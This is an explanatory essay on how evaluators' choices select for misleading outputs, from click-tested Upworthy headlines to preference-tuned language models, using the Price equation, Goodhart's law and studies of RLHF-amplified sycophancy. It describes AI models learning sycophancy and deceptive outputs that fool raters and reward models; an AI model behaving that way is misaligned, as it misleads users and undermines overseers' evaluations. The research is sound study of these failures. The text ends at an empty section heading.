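# How Evaluators' Choices Can Select for Misleading Outputs: Headlines, Feeds and Preference-Tuned Models

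## Misleading output without an intention to mislead

Evaluator-driven deception is misleading output that becomes common because the people or systems judging it keep choosing it, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. It can arise in news headlines that editors test on readers, in social media feeds that software orders by predicted clicks and replies, and in chatbots that companies train on people's ratings. In each case, an evaluator (a reader, a rater, a user, or sometimes another program) decides which outputs are kept, usually without being able to check whether they are accurate.

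In an invented example, an editor has a story about a trial in which forty migraine patients took an old blood-pressure pill, and their average number of headache days fell from eight a month to seven. One patient told the reporter she had gone a month without an attack. The editor writes five headlines, believes all five are fair, and has the website show each to a fifth of the morning's readers. Four mention the trial, its size or the one-day difference, and about two in a hundred readers click on each. The fifth is "The cheap pill that stopped her migraines", and three in a hundred click on it. By noon the website shows every visitor the fifth headline, which implies that the pill is a remedy, although the article reports only an average improvement of one day a month and one patient's anecdote.

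This happened in four steps. First, the five candidate headlines varied, and one happened to overpromise. Second, the readers, acting as evaluators, judged the headlines on limited evidence, because readers decide whether to click before they have read the article. Third, the website kept the version that readers preferred. Fourth, the next candidates resembled the last winner, because the editor and colleagues saw the week's figures and wrote more headlines about single patients.

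The problem starts at the second step. Readers who had the article in front of them could have marked the fifth headline down, but a click doesn't record that judgment. A reader who clicks, finds no remedy and leaves annoyed still adds one to the count. The fourth step turns a single bad headline into a house style. How fast that happens depends on the selection pressure, meaning how strongly approval determines what survives. The pressure is weak with five headlines on one morning and much stronger with thirty versions of every story every day.

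### Click tests, reward models and best-of-N

The editor ran an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to see different versions and compares a measured response. Because the assignment is random, a difference in clicks too large to be chance must come from the headlines. The test shows which version drew more clicks, but not why. Clicks are one kind of engagement, a term for recorded behaviour that also includes replies, viewing time and return visits.

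With chatbots the candidates are responses. A language model does not hold one fixed answer to a prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible response and draws from that distribution, which engineers call the model's policy. Preference tuning changes the policy using judgments of which outputs people prefer, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the usual version, raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. It gives each response a score r, and a common choice is to set the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at

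1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so that equal scores mean a coin flip and a lead of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time. Finally the developers adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. The reward model can stand in for the raters millions of times over, and it learns their blind spots along with their taste. If raters cannot tell an invented citation from a real one, their picks contain nothing that would teach the reward model to mark it down.

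Best-of-N is simpler. The system draws N responses, scores them all, and shows the user the highest-scoring one. A larger N increases the selection pressure. This doesn't change the policy, so the same policy generates the responses to the next prompt. Best-of-N therefore has the first three steps but lacks the fourth, unless developers then train the model on the highest-scoring responses.

### Two accounts of deception

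The editor's website did not deceive anyone, on the account that most philosophers of lying hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Many of these philosophers use "mislead" more broadly, for causing a false belief whether or not on purpose.

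A statement can mislead even if it is true. In one of the entry's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. The migraine headline works in much the same way, since the patient's attacks did stop, but only for a month. Unlike Mary, though, the editor did not want anyone to draw the wrong conclusion.

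The philosopher Thomas Carson offers a looser definition that comes closer to newsroom practice. A deceiver need not believe the claim is false, as long as they don't believe it is true. For example, someone with no opinion about a bridge who persuades a friend that it is safe has deceived the friend if the bridge is dangerous. Carson's definition would include an editor who wanted readers to believe in the pill and did not care whether it worked, but not the software that counted clicks or an editor who wanted only clicks.

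The second account comes from biology, where requiring intentions would rule out most of the standard examples. The philosopher Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, uses a simple game: a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act that affects them both. The game also covers signalling "where no plausible account of mental life is available", bacteria included. Strategies spread according to the replicator equation,

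dp(A)/dt = p(A) [U(A) − U],

where p(A) is the share of the population using strategy A, U(A) is the average payoff to A, and U is the average payoff across the population. Skyrms applies it to imitation as well as to breeding. If A is a style of headline and payoffs are clicks, a style that draws more clicks than average gains share. The equation has no term for accuracy, which makes a difference only where it changes the payoff.

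Skyrms also has a measure of misleading that does not require beliefs. A signal carries information about a state by changing its probability, measured as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. It is misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises that of another. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that today's paper reports a pill that stops migraines, and the headline raises this to 60%, but the paper reports no such pill. The headline has carried about 2.6 bits in favour of the false state and lowered the probability of the true one from 90% to 40%, a loss of about 1.2 bits. Skyrms counts misinformation as deception when senders send it systematically and benefit to the receiver's detriment.

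Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, accept the general idea but find the formula too broad. In one of their games, there are three equally likely states, and the sender uses the same signal in the first two. When the second state is the actual one, the signal raises the probability of the first from a third to a half, so the formula counts it as misinformation. But the signal also raises the probability of the true state from a third to a half, and the receiver correctly rules out the third state. A vague headline such as "Hospital tests old pill on migraine" similarly makes several outcomes seem more likely to the reader, most of them wrong, but it would be odd to call it misleading for that. A better test is whether the receiver ends up further from the truth overall.

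Artiga and Paternotte (2017) give the plainest version of the functional account in *Deception*. Something is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation, or to keep a receiver from learning something, and it succeeds. By function they mean the effect that explains why the thing still exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it explains why there are hearts today. They drop Skyrms's condition about benefit and expense, partly because people tell white lies that help the listener and leave the teller worse off. This seems right for headlines and chatbots, since a reader may enjoy the migraine story, and a user may feel better after a flattering answer, yet both may come away believing something false.

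Many orchids mislead pollinators without any intention to do so. Most flowering plants reward their pollinators with nectar or pollen. *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)* estimates that 6,500 to 8,000 orchid species, around a third of the family, offer no reward and attract pollinators by deception. Most of them imitate flowers that do provide food. Orchids in at least 22 genera instead imitate female insects, and according to *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?*, the main attraction is typically the copied sex pheromone. A male tries to mate with the flower and carries its pollen to the next one.

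The orchid case has all four steps: flowers vary in scent, male insects judge them by smell and appearance, the flowers that fool more males produce more seed, and the seedlings resemble their parents. Orchids have no intentions, but the scent is not an accident, because it persists by fooling males. The males are the evaluators, and their choices produced the imitation that fools them.

This argument does not depend on genes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also counts individual learning and social transmission as selective mechanisms, and an editor who copies last week's most successful headline is doing both.

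### Deception or just error?

The main objection to dropping intent from the definition of deception is that deception could then no longer be distinguished from error, and people often pass on false beliefs by mistake. A father who mistakenly tells his son that the keys are on the desk, when they are in the car, has misled him, but hardly anyone would say he deceived him. Requiring intent clearly excludes such cases, and a definition without it has to exclude them some other way.

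Artiga and Paternotte use a signal's history to distinguish deception from error. Tufted capuchin monkeys give alarm calls when they believe a predator is near, and sometimes they are wrong. A mistaken call misinforms the group, but that is not its function, because the monkeys have such calls because the calls were right often enough to be useful. Subordinate capuchins also give the alarm when there is no predator, which distracts dominant animals from food. That practice continues because it misinforms. Artiga and Paternotte add a harder case, in which a sudden mutation makes part of a population misuse a signal. The misuse is widespread and misleading, but they still class it as something like a collective error, because its effect on receivers did not cause it to spread.

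The same test applies to headlines. If a news agency gets a casualty figure wrong and two hundred papers print it, the error spreads for reasons unrelated to readers' choices. The migraine headline is different if it won because readers expected a remedy. An intermediate case is a headline that wins because it is short, when the words cut were "in a small trial". Readers' choices made it common, so it belongs under evaluator-driven deception, but on the strict functional account it is a by-product, since the false impression did not help it win. Telling these cases apart takes evidence about what the evaluators were responding to, and a later section explains how to get it.

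A headline style a few months old may have a function, even though biological functions usually take many generations to form. Artiga and Paternotte argue that recent selection is enough, and they point out that plenty of accepted adaptations are recent or unstable. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, adopts a theory on which a function is whatever natural selection "or some comparable selection process" recently favoured. A newsroom's daily click test looks like a comparable process.

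Krstić also describes people in roughly the editor's position. Women in Renaissance Venice used drops of belladonna, a plant extract, to widen their pupils because wide pupils looked beautiful. According to Krstić, they looked attractive because pupils widen with sexual arousal, so the drops gave a false impression of interest. The women knew that the drops worked but not why. Similarly, an editor can know that stories about single patients do better without knowing that this is because readers expect a cure. If the editor works this out and carries on, the deception becomes intentional.

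Krstić anticipates a charge of circularity, because cases like belladonna are meant to support the functional theory, but that theory is what classifies them as deception in the first place. Krstić replies that rival theories of animal deception classify them the same way. This reply is limited because those rivals had already dropped the requirement of intention, and a philosopher who thinks intention is essential to human deception has no reason to defer to them. Such a philosopher can call the outputs "misleading" instead of deceptive, and it would still be true that the evaluators' choices made them common.

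### Misleading and merely engaging

Much of the evidence on headlines and feeds measures something other than whether outputs mislead. An output misleads when it leaves people with less accurate beliefs about its subject, and it can be emotional, divisive or badly made without doing that. The headline "Mother asks inquest why the pool gate was open" is upsetting but may be completely accurate. A report that the senate split along party lines will anger both parties without misinforming them. A padded list of ten true facts is poor work but doesn't mislead. Conversely, a calm, well-written paragraph that gives the wrong dose of a medicine is misleading, and measuring its tone would not reveal the error.

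A chatbot's warm, encouraging manner is a matter of style, while sycophancy is endorsing what a user believes or wants to hear when accuracy or sound judgment calls for something else. The two often occur together, and a rater who likes a response may not know which one made them like it.

Researchers often measure tone because software can count the negative words in a hundred thousand headlines in minutes, whereas a person has to read each article to judge whether its headline fits. Results about tone are still relevant, because if angry headlines win more clicks and also overstate more, clicks will favour overstatement. However, a study that counts angry words supports only the first of those two claims. Supporting the second requires gold labels, which are judgments of correctness made with better information than the evaluator had, for example by a checker who has read the whole article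 or a pharmacist who looks up the dose. Gold labels also let researchers calculate an evaluator's false positive rate, the share of wrong or misleading outputs that the evaluator approves.

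## How selection concentrates misleading outputs

Suppose a checker who has read every article finds that 10% of a newsroom's candidate headlines mislead. Readers don't see the checker's findings. A misleading headline draws twice as many clicks as an honest one, and the website keeps headlines in proportion to their clicks. Out of a hundred candidates, the ten misleading ones then have a combined weight of 20 and the ninety honest ones a combined weight of 90, so misleading headlines make up 20/110, or 18.2%, of those the website keeps.

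If each new batch of candidates has the same mix as the last round's survivors, and readers' tastes stay the same, each further round doubles the odds again. The odds of a misleading headline against an honest one start at 1 to 9, then go to 2 to 9, 4 to 9, 8 to 9, 16 to 9 and 32 to 9. After five rounds, 32 of every 41 headlines (78%) are misleading.

### The covariance formula

Let g be 1 for a misleading candidate and 0 for an honest one, so that E[g], the average of g over the candidate pool, is the misleading share. Let w be the weight that approval gives each candidate, scaled so that it averages 1 over the pool. After selection the misleading share is E[wg], and because E[w] = 1, the change is

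E[wg] − E[g] = E[wg] − E[w]E[g] = Cov(w, g).

Selection changes the share of misleading outputs by the covariance, across the candidate pool, between being misleading and the weight a candidate gets from approval. The covariance is positive if misleading candidates get more than the average weight and negative if they get less. A given positive covariance raises the share by the same amount whether readers click on misleading headlines because they falsely promise a cure or because they happen to be short.

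For a yes-or-no property, the covariance simplifies to p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀), where p is the misleading share and w₁ and w₀ are the average weights of misleading and honest candidates. In the example, the scaled weights are 2/1.1 = 1.82 and 1/1.1 = 0.91. Their difference is also 0.91, so the share rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.082, from 10% to 18.2%. The factor p(1 − p) measures how mixed the pool is and is small when nearly all candidates are of one kind, so the share climbs slowly at first and fastest in the third and fourth rounds, from 31% to 64%.

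### Reward-trained policies and best-of-N

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves versions of this result for language models. Here x is a prompt, y is a response, and g(x, y) is any bounded measure of bad behaviour, for instance 1 if the response endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The reward model's score is r(x, y), and the base policy is the model before preference tuning. Tuning aims to maximize the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of distance from the base policy. β is the selection pressure, since a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the base policy.

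The policy that solves this problem exactly takes the base policy's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(βr), and divides by Z, the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's responses. The factor e^(βr)/Z is therefore the weight w. Theorem 1 says that for any prompt and any β above zero,

average g after tuning − average g before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the base policy's responses. If 10% of those responses are sycophantic and each scores exactly one point above the others, then β = 0.69 doubles their relative weight and the share goes to 18.2%, as with the headlines. Five such rounds, each starting from the policy that the last one produced, have the same effect as one round at β = 3.47, because the exponents add. In this idealised setting, repeated tuning and stronger tuning are the same thing.

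Theorem 2 covers weak pressure. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change in the average of g is close to β Cov(g, r). Under the theorem, if Cov(g, r) averaged over a distribution of prompts is positive, then for some β₀ > 0, tuning at any positive β up to β₀ raises the average of g. On a single prompt with a yes-or-no g, the covariance is positive when sycophantic responses score higher on average than the others, a gap called the reward tilt. With the one-point gap and β = 0.1, the approximation predicts a rise of 0.9 percentage points, and the exact formula gives 0.94. How often real reward models have such a tilt is an empirical question for the discussion of chatbots trained on raters' preferences.

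Theorem 3 deals with best-of-N. Let U(y) be the probability that a fresh response from the base policy scores no higher than y. A response beats N − 1 independent rivals with probability U^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner, so its weight is N U^(N−1) and

average g after selection − average g before = N Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

Raising U to a higher power concentrates the weight on the top of the ranking. If every misleading response outscored every honest one, best-of-N would return an honest response only when all N draws were honest. If 10% of the pool were misleading, the misleading share of the responses shown to users would be 1 − 0.9^N, or 19% for two draws, 41% for five and 65% for ten.

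The proof assumes that two responses never tie for the highest score, which is reasonable for a reward model that outputs long decimals but not for thumbs-up ratings. If all misleading responses score 1 and all honest ones score 0, best-of-2 raises the misleading share by nine points, while the formula as written gives 1.8 points. Breaking ties with a random number, and including that number in the ranking, corrects the formula.

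### The Price equation

Biologists have used the same covariance since 1970, when George Price published a general equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* describes its two parts: selection, which is the change due to some parents having more offspring than others, and transmission, which is the change due to offspring not perfectly resembling their parents. If s is the trait and Δs is the difference between parent and offspring, then

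change in average s = Cov(w, s) + E[w Δs].

When offspring are exact copies, Δs is zero and only the covariance remains. *The Price Equation Program* says researchers have widely used this special case to study natural selection. The replicator equation, which Skyrms applies to signals, describes the same process in continuous time.

The transmission term matters in a newsroom because writers don't copy last week's winners exactly. Suppose a sub-editor rewrites a quarter of the surviving misleading headlines to make them honest before other writers copy them. Selection still adds 8.2 points to the misleading share in the first round, but transmission takes away 4.5, so the share ends at 13.6% instead of 18.2%. Over many rounds it levels off at 50%. To keep the share from rising at all, the sub-editor would have to fix nearly half of the surviving misleading headlines every round.

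*Price's equation made clear* cautions that a covariance does not always describe selection, although every kind of selection has one. For example, misleading headlines may draw more clicks on a site whose editor never looks at the click counts. Clicks are then correlated with misleadingness, but neither is related to w, which measures what survives.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation for reinforcement learning and test it on a small language model. They study traits that the reward does not target. In a familiar example from animal breeding, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness and within a few generations had foxes with spotted coats and floppy ears. In the language-model test, the trait was a form of sycophancy. The model solved multiple-choice arithmetic problems whose prompts included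 another person's suggested answer, and it was rewarded only for correct answers, whether or not they matched the suggestion. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training condition. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the model 512 further questions with wrong suggestions and checked whether its answer changed when the suggestion did.

Models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in one of three training runs where suggestions were right half the time, and in two of three runs at both 75% and 90%. At 10% and 25%, and in runs with no suggestions, the effect stayed near zero. This is probably because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a model that can't yet do the arithmetic gets more reward by copying suggestions that are right more often than that. The habit spread even though the experiment never rewarded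 a wrong answer, and it became harmful when the suggestions stopped being reliable.

The covariance accounted for the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.016 on average in every condition. This checks the equation's arithmetic more than its ability to predict, because Soubki and colleagues calculate w by comparing each response's probability before and after an update. The equation therefore accounts for a change that has already happened. Forecasting the next hundred updates would require further assumptions about how the model and its traits evolve. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has since introduced a related framework for the training pressures that make traits more common.

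### Selection can also remove misleading outputs

The covariance changes sign if evaluators can detect the error and mark it down. If honest headlines get twice the weight of misleading ones, the misleading share falls from 10% to 5.3% after one round and to 0.3% after five. Selection isn't harmful in itself, and a newsroom whose readers reliably punished overstatement would want as much selection as possible.

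Selection raises the share of misleading outputs if the evaluator approves them at a higher rate than honest ones, and lowers it if the evaluator approves them at a lower rate. The false positive rate alone therefore doesn't determine which way the share moves. Suppose 10% of outputs are misleading, and two evaluators each approve 30% of those. If the first evaluator approves 90% of honest outputs, the misleading share falls to 3.6% among approved outputs. If the second approves only 15% of honest outputs, perhaps because accurate headlines are duller, the share rises to 18.2%.

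A good evaluator still approves many bad items, though. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, gives each item two numbers, a true value and an approval score, and assumes that the two are jointly normal, both with an average of zero and with correlation ρ. An item is harmful if its value is below zero, and the evaluator approves it if its score is above zero. The share of all items that are both harmful and approved is then

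1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

The formula comes from writing value as Z₁ and approval as ρZ₁ + √(1 − ρ²)Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. Plotted on the axes Z₁ and Z₂, the items form a round cloud, and the harmful-but-approved ones fill a wedge with its point at the centre and an angle of π/2 − arcsin(ρ). Dividing that angle by the full circle, 2π, gives the share.

An evaluator whose scores are unrelated to value wrongly approves, in this sense, a quarter of all items. The figure falls to 16.7% at ρ = 0.5 and is still 10.2% at ρ = 0.8. Because the evaluator approves half of the items, about one in five approved items is harmful at ρ = 0.8. Reducing that to one in twenty requires a correlation of about 0.99.

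The formula describes a single pass at a lenient cut-off, where most mistakes are borderline cases. At ρ = 0.8, an item whose approval score is two standard deviations above average has only a 0.4% chance of being harmful, so under these assumptions a stricter cut-off would make the winners safer. The formula shows that even a good evaluator gives many harmful candidates positive scores. Whether selection then favours them depends on what the scores look like at the top and on how the next candidates arise.

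### Eicher's simulation

Eicher explores that second question with a simulated population of AI models. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a true value and an approval score. A test consists of questions that activate some of the beliefs, and a model's result is the average approval score of those beliefs. Models with better results leave more copies in the next generation, using the same kind of exponential weight as in Theorem 1. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its true value is negative but its approval score is positive.

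In the simplest version, where models are copied exactly, the final share of deceptive beliefs depended almost entirely on the correlation ρ, averaging 35% at ρ = 0 and falling to zero at ρ = 1. Selection pressure changed how quickly the population settled but had little effect on the final deceptive share, which stayed between 19% and 21% across all its settings. This makes sense because, without new variation, the population can only converge on one of the models it started with.

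Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters. The benign and deceptive clusters had the same average approval score but opposite average values, so the evaluator could not tell them apart. A neutral cluster scored lower on approval. When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive, which Eicher calls troubling. The true increase is smaller than the two percentages make it look, because the 10% counts only beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, while the 32% counts every belief with negative value and positive approval, including some from the neutral cluster.

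Adding mutation, which occasionally swaps one of a model's beliefs for a random one from the pool, gave selection a continuing supply of variation to act on. Under the strongest pressure, the average test result rose from 0.70 to 0.96. With mutation, average true value was slightly lower under the strongest pressure than under the weakest (−0.083 against −0.058), so the better test results did not reflect higher true value.

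The last set of simulations changed the tests. In one, the evaluator kept replacing questions to target beliefs that were common in successful models or poorly covered. This alone did not help; test results did not change significantly, and true value fell by 0.060. An evaluator whose correlation with true value improved over time cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but the models' test results also dropped. When Eicher combined changing tests, an improving evaluator and mutation, the deceptive share fell by 8.7 percentage points and true value rose by 0.122, with test results about the same as the baseline.

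Eicher attributes the combined result to synergy, but the experiment can't establish that. Eicher compared the full combination with the baseline but did not test the components in pairs, so an improving evaluator with mutation might have done as well without the changing tests. The simulation also assumes that beliefs act independently, that their effects add up, and that all evaluators judge alike. It includes no language model or human rater. It is best read as a demonstration that refreshing the tests doesn't necessarily help if the evaluator's judgment stays the same, and we can infer little about real systems from the effect sizes.

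### Goodhart's law and the winner's curse

Goodhart's law is the usual name for what happens when people select hard on an imperfect measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) traces it from a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin, to Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it. The common wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four mechanisms into which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split the law. Three of them can produce misleading outputs without anyone intending it.

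Regressional Goodhart arises because the measure differs from the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. Extremal Goodhart arises when selection reaches candidates unlike those on which the measure seemed to work. Among ordinary headlines, a concrete one may well be both more clickable and more informative than a vague one, but editors who keep selecting for clicks end up with misleading headlines like the one about the pill that stopped her migraines. Causal Goodhart arises when the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a reward model that learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on its score then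 produces longer answers that are no better.

The remaining mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, requires a producer who games the measure, such as a writer who knows that a headline is false and that it will win.

The winner's curse is closely related to the regressional kind. When many candidates have noisy scores, the highest score tends to overstate that candidate's merit, because coming top usually takes some luck. Suppose thirty headlines would each draw clicks from 2% of readers in the long run. If the website shows each to a thousand readers, the best will score about 2.9% by chance alone. With five headlines, the best would score about 2.5%. An editor who takes the winner's score as its real appeal will expect too many clicks the next day, and this overestimate grows with the number of headlines tested.

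Testing the winner again on new readers removes this kind of luck but not exaggeration, which selection favors in the same way. Suppose a headline's appeal is the sum of two independent parts, the substance of the story and the exaggeration in the wording, and that both vary equally among candidates. Even if chance didn't affect the click counts, the winner among five headlines would on average be 0.8 standard deviations more exaggerated than a typical candidate, and the winner among thirty would be 1.4. Each winner would also be more substantial by the same amount. A second test would confirm the result because the new readers would like the exaggeration as much as the first readers did.

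*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to correct, using Bayes' rule. In the exaggeration example, the correction would credit the winner with only half its lead, because on average the other half comes from wording. This requires knowing how much of the variation is exaggeration, which takes gold labels. The correction also shrinks every lead by the same proportion, so the same headline still wins.

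The strength of Goodhart's law depends on how the measure's error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an independent error. If the error is normally distributed, the law is very weak, because most very high scores come from a combination of merit and error. This fits the 0.4% figure above. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are common enough that, among the top scores, higher scores go with lower merit. A newsroom could be in this position if most wording changes shift clicks by a few per cent but an occasional false claim of a cure multiplies them tenfold.

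### Extreme scores and empty pools

For the same reason, misleading responses can spread even when their average weight starts below that of honest ones. Suppose 90% of responses are honest with a weight of 1 per round, 8% are clumsily misleading with a weight of 0.5, and 2% are skilfully misleading with a weight of 2. The average weight of a misleading response is 0.8, and after one round the misleading share falls from 10% to 8.2%, so the evaluator seems to be working. But it is filtering out only the clumsy responses while favouring the skilful ones it can't detect, so the misleading share returns to 10% after the second round and reaches 42% after the fifth.

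The reversal can also go the other way. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which sycophantic responses always score 1, while the others usually score 0 and very occasionally score much higher. If one in ten of the others scores 5 and the rest score 0, their average is 0.5, and weak tuning makes the model more sycophantic, as Theorem 2 implies. Once β passes about 0.3, the rare high scores raise the others' average of e^(βr) above that of the sycophantic responses, and sycophancy falls below its starting level. Theorem 1 holds throughout, but applying it requires the whole distribution of scores, so the two average scores aren't enough to predict the effect of strong selection.

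If none or all of the candidates in the pool are misleading, the covariance is zero and selection cannot change the misleading share. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model confident enough to give the correct answer whatever the user believes produces almost no sycophantic responses for selection to amplify. This protection is only partial for language models, because a policy gives some probability to nearly every response. A misleading answer that starts at one in a million and doubles its odds each round makes up about half of the outputs after twenty rounds. The covariance also doesn't explain how misleading candidates enter a pool that has none. They can come from writers who try something different, or from training that changes a model's answers to questions it was never trained on.

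## Headlines chosen by click tests

Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 to spread "stuff that matters", tested headlines for every article it published. Its records are probably the largest public record of headline tests. According to Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023), the company told its writers in a 2012 slide deck to write 25 headlines for every story, on the theory that desperate writers start to think more freely.

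Editors picked a few of these headlines, typically four or five, and paired each with a picture to make what the staff called a package. When a visitor opened a page, the software displayed one randomly chosen package, often in a sidebar. It counted this as one impression and recorded whether the visitor clicked. A package's click rate is its clicks divided by its impressions.

The editors followed the running totals on a dashboard. As Matias, Munger and colleagues explain in *The Upworthy Research Archive* (2021), the editors stopped a test when they felt they had enough information, then published one package across the whole site. They sometimes chose a package that had not done best. If they disliked all the results, they could write new packages and test again. Stopping at will makes the winner's curse worse, because editors can end the test while a package they favour happens to be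 ahead.

Writers at Upworthy then learned from the winning headlines, and many other publishers adopted the style of its most widely shared stories. In 2015 Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologised for what this had done to the internet. Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues simulated the process in *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2021), using a model of readers' clicks based on Upworthy's data. Adding a click tester to a simulated social network made the headlines that spread through it more alike. The result is preliminary, and the simulation assumes that all readers have the same tastes, which makes uniformity more likely.

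Readers in such a test choose before they have seen the article. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* (2019) notes that this is a general problem with information as a product, since people can only judge a story by reading it. Upworthy's best-known headline style exploited the problem by withholding the key fact, which publishers call the curiosity gap. In an early example from *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025), the site's founders took a video whose caption said only that Zach Wahls was speaking about family and renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". It drew 17 million views. The second caption isn't false, but people had to click to find out what the video was about.

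### The Upworthy Research Archive

The archive covers 24 January 2013 to 30 April 2015 and contains 32,487 tests of 150,817 packages. Upworthy showed these packages about 538 million times and received about 8.2 million clicks, so the average package had roughly 3,600 impressions and 54 clicks. For each package, the archive records the headline, the date, the impressions and clicks, a code for the picture, the article's opening lines, and whether the editors chose it as the winner. It does not include the pictures themselves, data on individual readers, or what readers did after clicking on a tested package. A companion file lists 78,232 packages that Upworthy did not test against others, including drafts that editors turned down.

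This provides most of what the covariance formula requires: the candidate headlines, readers' responses to them, and the headlines that were kept. It lacks g, the label for whether a headline misleads. To assign that label, someone would have to find the articles and read them.

Matias (2024) reported that 22% of the tests were probably not properly randomised. Outside researchers had noticed that packages in the same test sometimes had suspiciously unequal numbers of impressions. The likely cause was a web cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. Between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, the cache seems to have stored a page with one package, shown that copy to everyone until it expired, and then done the same with the next package. Different headlines were therefore shown at different times, and a headline might have won because of who was reading when it appeared.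 Matias and colleagues alerted the seven teams that had published causal research using the archive. Those teams repeated their analyses without data from that period, and none of their findings changed materially.

### Wording that wins clicks

The best-known finding from the archive is that negative words in headlines increase clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used standard word lists to count positive and negative words in 53,699 headlines from 12,448 tests, and compared headlines written for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so at the average click rate of 1.39%, an extra negative word adds about three clicks per ten thousand impressions.

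An effect this small rarely decides a test. Suppose two headlines differ in appeal only because one has an extra negative word, and each gets the archive's average number of impressions. The negative headline would get about 55 clicks on average and the other 54, but chance typically shifts the difference by about ten. The negative headline would win only about 55% of the time. If half the headlines in a large pool had the extra word and the site paired them at random, about 52% of the winners would have it. The effect would add up over many rounds, but far more slowly than in the earlier example, where misleading headlines drew twice as many clicks.

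Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, found that a headline's wording only weakly predicts whether it wins. They tried to predict the winner in 24,333 pairs of headlines from the archive, using pronouns, articles, emotional words, length and readability. Their model was right 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Negative words helped in their analysis too, but positive words had no clear effect. Both teams had settled their hypotheses and methods on a smaller sample before they received the main data, so neither could pick whichever result looked best afterwards.

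The effect of negative words also depended on the emotion they expressed. Robertson and colleagues found that sad words increased clicks, fearful words reduced them, and angry words made no clear difference. They had expected all three to increase clicks. On this evidence, frightening words would not attract more clicks to a headline that exaggerated a danger.

Upworthy randomised whole headlines, not single words, so a headline with a negative word usually differed from its rivals in other ways. In one test, all four headlines contained a negative word. The winner, with a click rate of 1.10%, said only that the writer had known which one she would pick and that they still found it crushing. The last-placed headline, with 0.66%, mentioned that the story involved cartoons. The winner may have done better because it withheld more.

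Aubin Le Quéré and Matias studied withheld information directly by scoring how concrete each headline was. They averaged published ratings of individual words, in which "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" 1.62, and gave names of people and places a 5. The scores correlated at 0.61 with the ratings that 176 volunteers gave to whole headlines. Across 8,977 tests, the effect of concreteness on clicks depended on the average score of the headlines in the test. In the 8.7% of tests where the average was below 2.58, the more concrete headlines drew more clicks. In the 50.9% where it was above 3.06, the vaguer ones did. For the tests with the most concrete headlines, the model predicts a click rate of 1.17% for a relatively vague headline and 1.06% for a relatively concrete one, which is a bigger difference than one negative word makes.

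Selection for clicks at Upworthy mostly favoured vaguer headlines, but only up to a point. Vaguer headlines may have done well partly because people who visited a site famous for teasing headlines liked them more than most readers do.

*The Language That Drives Engagement* (Banerjee and Urminsky, 2025) tested a much wider range of cues that earlier research and industry advice had recommended. The cues affected clicks overall, but not always in the direction that research and advice had suggested. This gives editors a reason to test headlines instead of trusting their own judgment, but it also means a test can favour a feature that nobody planned. Some winning features are harmless or even useful. Harvard Magazine's *Simple Headlines Are Better* (2024) describes research on Washington Post and Upworthy headlines in which common, short words drew more readers.

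None of these studies measures deception, and a vague headline can leave readers curious without giving them a false belief. A direct test would need reliable labels of which headlines were misleading, to check whether those won more often than their rivals.

### What readers come away believing

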